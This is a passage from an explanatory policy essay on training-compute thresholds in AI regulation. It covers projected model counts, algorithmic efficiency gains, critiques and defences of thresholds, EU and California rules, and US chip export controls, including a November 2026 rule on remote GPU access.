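The count for 2030 ranges from 61 to 528. The most expensive cluster costs $30 billion by 2030 in the low scenario and $1 trillion in the high one. Improvements in hardware and longer training made little difference to the count, because their plausible ranges were far narrower than that for investment. The total number of notable models and how computing power is shared among them mattered more than either.

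*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It reaches the second figure about a year later than Epoch AI's central projection does. Epoch AI leaves out models that aren't notable and later versions built on the same training run, and neither projection is a count of the models regulators will have to inspect.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, roughly one for each model on Epoch AI's list a year earlier. The number of developers, which was growing more slowly than the number of models, may be a better guide to the unit's workload, since one company can use the same safety procedures for several models.

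Outsiders can't always tell which side of a threshold a model is on. Only nine of the 33 estimates on Epoch AI's list had its "high-precision" label. The list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, but Epoch AI's current figure of 2.1 × 10^26 is above it. OpenAI presumably knows the true figure, so the law can work if developers report honestly or if the regulator can inspect their records.

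### The same ability needs less compute

A fixed threshold also misses more over time, because of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in

years = log 10 / log g

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed to train a model with a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (1 / log₁₀ 3). Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models first become dangerous at that level of training computation. About 2.1 years later, a developer can train an equally dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

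The answer depends heavily on a rate that researchers still dispute:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, close to Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 8.8 years |
| 1.8-fold, the low end of the range Epoch AI gave in 2025 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold, the high end of the same range | 1.4 years |
| 16- to 60-fold, MIRI's estimate for catching up with existing models | 7 to 10 months |

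A lawmaker who trusted the 2020 assumption would have expected a threshold to remain useful for most of a decade. Instead, the law would have been out of date before its first serious review, because of the same mistake that made Cotra's forecast twenty years late.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. At the rental prices used earlier for Grok 4, 10^26 FLOP costs about $120 million to $240 million. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year, the cost of a given result falls about 4.5-fold a year, or a thousandfold in 4.6 years. A result that only the richest companies could afford at first would then cost less than $250,000. The exact date is uncertain, but the trend gradually moves any particular ability from the large data centres that regulators can watch towards the cheap, widely owned machines that the old forecasters imagined.

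There are good reasons to move a threshold in either direction. A regulator would have to divide it by three every year to keep catching models with the same abilities, or multiply it by about five every year to keep covering only the few largest models. Starting from 10^26, the first policy gives 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and the second gives 2.5 × 10^27, which is 225 times the first. Because a single number can't serve both purposes for long, lawmakers have to decide whether the threshold is there to catch a known danger or to give them an early look at models nobody has tested before.

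### How well compute predicts risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, doubted that compute thresholds were useful to begin with. She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other figure, that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that some harms, such as leaking private data, occur in much smaller models. Cohere, which develops language models and so has a stake in the rules, repeated much of the argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

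One of Hooker's main pieces of evidence was that small models had begun to beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion connections, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. But the laws set their thresholds by training compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per connection for each token, the smaller model took 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger one 4 × 10^24. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, though it had 22 times as many connections. Getting better performance from a fifth of the compute is still a striking improvement for models released less than a year apart, but both models were below every general threshold.

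Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. That argument weakened in 2025, when GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, disappointed many users. Training compute still separates the leading models from the great majority of others, but it is less reliable for ranking the leaders.

Using more computation when a model runs can also replace some of its training. A developer can let the model reason through a problem at length, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as capable as one above it. A model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per task, but on one test performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.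 If a threshold included this computation, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know in advance. The paper suggests that a second, lower training threshold might help.

Computation at the time of use is somewhat less worrying for regulators than computation in training, because the user has to pay for it again with each task. A criminal who steals an ordinary model gets all its abilities at once, but if the model needs a large data centre to do anything dangerous, the criminal must also get access to one.

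Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one can get similar abilities with much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of thresholds, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. In both cases somebody has to train the strong model first, so a threshold should still give the regulator a warning, but the regulator won't learn from it who has since copied the abilities. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from large ones if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

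Training might also become harder to detect. Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites. It accepts the threshold in the 2023 order as a way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but doubts that thresholds would work for rules that impose real costs. Spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of operations, so developers' legal duties would stay the same. It would mainly help dishonest developers evade inspectors who look for a single large building.

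### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they defend it for the narrower purpose of cheaply identifying which models deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative about risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. They are also expensive and open to manipulation, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that it is absent.

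On this view, crossing the threshold should lead to reports and tests, and the test results should decide which restrictions follow. The EU similarly requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number doesn't show that a platform is dangerous. Using the threshold this way answers the complaint that some large models are harmless, since those models only have to pass the tests. It does less about dangerous models below the threshold, which go untested unless the regulator has another way to notice them.

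The other common defence is that governments can change the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with technological developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware may be a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more people train a model of a given size but don't make that model more dangerous. They also suggested that regulators reconsider the threshold every couple of months.

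Nothing like that has happened in the EU. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Constant revision would also make planning harder for companies, which schedule training runs many months ahead and want to know which rules will apply.

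A threshold could instead move automatically. Hooker recommended basing it on a percentile of the models released each year and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In autumn 2026, that would have been just under 10^26 FLOP, based on the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This rule would keep the oversight workload manageable, since Epoch AI's central projection is that only 11 of the 162 notable models released in 2030 will be within a factor of ten of the largest. But each increase in the threshold would free some models from oversight without making them safer, and if the largest run is secret, nobody outside the company can work out where the threshold is.

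Some lawmakers have combined a limit on computation with a limit on cost. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, the amount of computation allowed under a dollar limit rises automatically. At the recent improvement of 49% a year, $100 million would buy about ten times as much computation after six years. The law would have to define cost carefully, because GPT-4 falls below $100 million on amortised cost but far above it on the purchase price of its cluster.

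California's current law bases its heaviest duties on revenue, applying them only to developers that take in more than $500 million a year. This spares small companies paperwork, but it relies on the assumption that a small company is unlikely to build something dangerous. That assumption is reasonable while training is expensive, but becomes less so as the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls.

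### What export controls assume about chips

US export controls, which restrict who can buy advanced chips, also depend on forecasts to succeed. Officials have to guess how far a permitted chip will lag behind the best and whether a rival can get computing power some other way.

US export controls originally covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. The US government had underestimated how much AI training a developer could do with slower links. In October 2023 it dropped the condition about links, which brought the H800 under the controls.

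Restricting the speed of each chip mostly affects the price of computation. The growth in training compute came mainly from spending, so a developer that can buy unlimited numbers of slower chips may still keep up. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 the US began to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. An H200 has about 40% of the Blackwell Ultra's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so it takes about two and a half H200s to match one Blackwell Ultra. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 2.5-fold disadvantage sets a developer back by about seven months. Extra costs for power and networking would add to the delay. A limit on the total number of chips would set the developer back much more.

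### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls focused on where a chip went and who owned it. But a developer can train a model on a chip without owning it or being in the same country, so the US government has now revised its rules.

The revision followed a period of confusion. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that this created an opening for Chinese companies to acquire advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, though it was unclear how many chips were involved. At the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with guidance explaining that sales to any company with a Chinese parent still needed a licence, because that requirement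 predated the Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2026).

The guidance covered chip purchases, and in November BIS announced a new rule on renting chips. According to BIS (2026), progress in cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use advanced American hardware from abroad, and the rule was meant to stop companies from using rented hardware to get round the existing controls.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November 2026 if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the parent company is based there. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia,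 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there might pass them on. There is an exception to this requirement for qualifying American companies.

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's newest price series uses a similar measure. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large cluster between two buildings.

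A cluster just below the limit, running at 40% utilisation, would need a little under four months to perform the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. A run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take it more than a century. The limit therefore allows enough compute to train a good Chinese model of 2025, but not enough to match the training compute of the leading American models of 2026. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, however, the same 760 chips will achieve as much in three years as 27 times that number would today. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the size of the limit to be one of the main issues.
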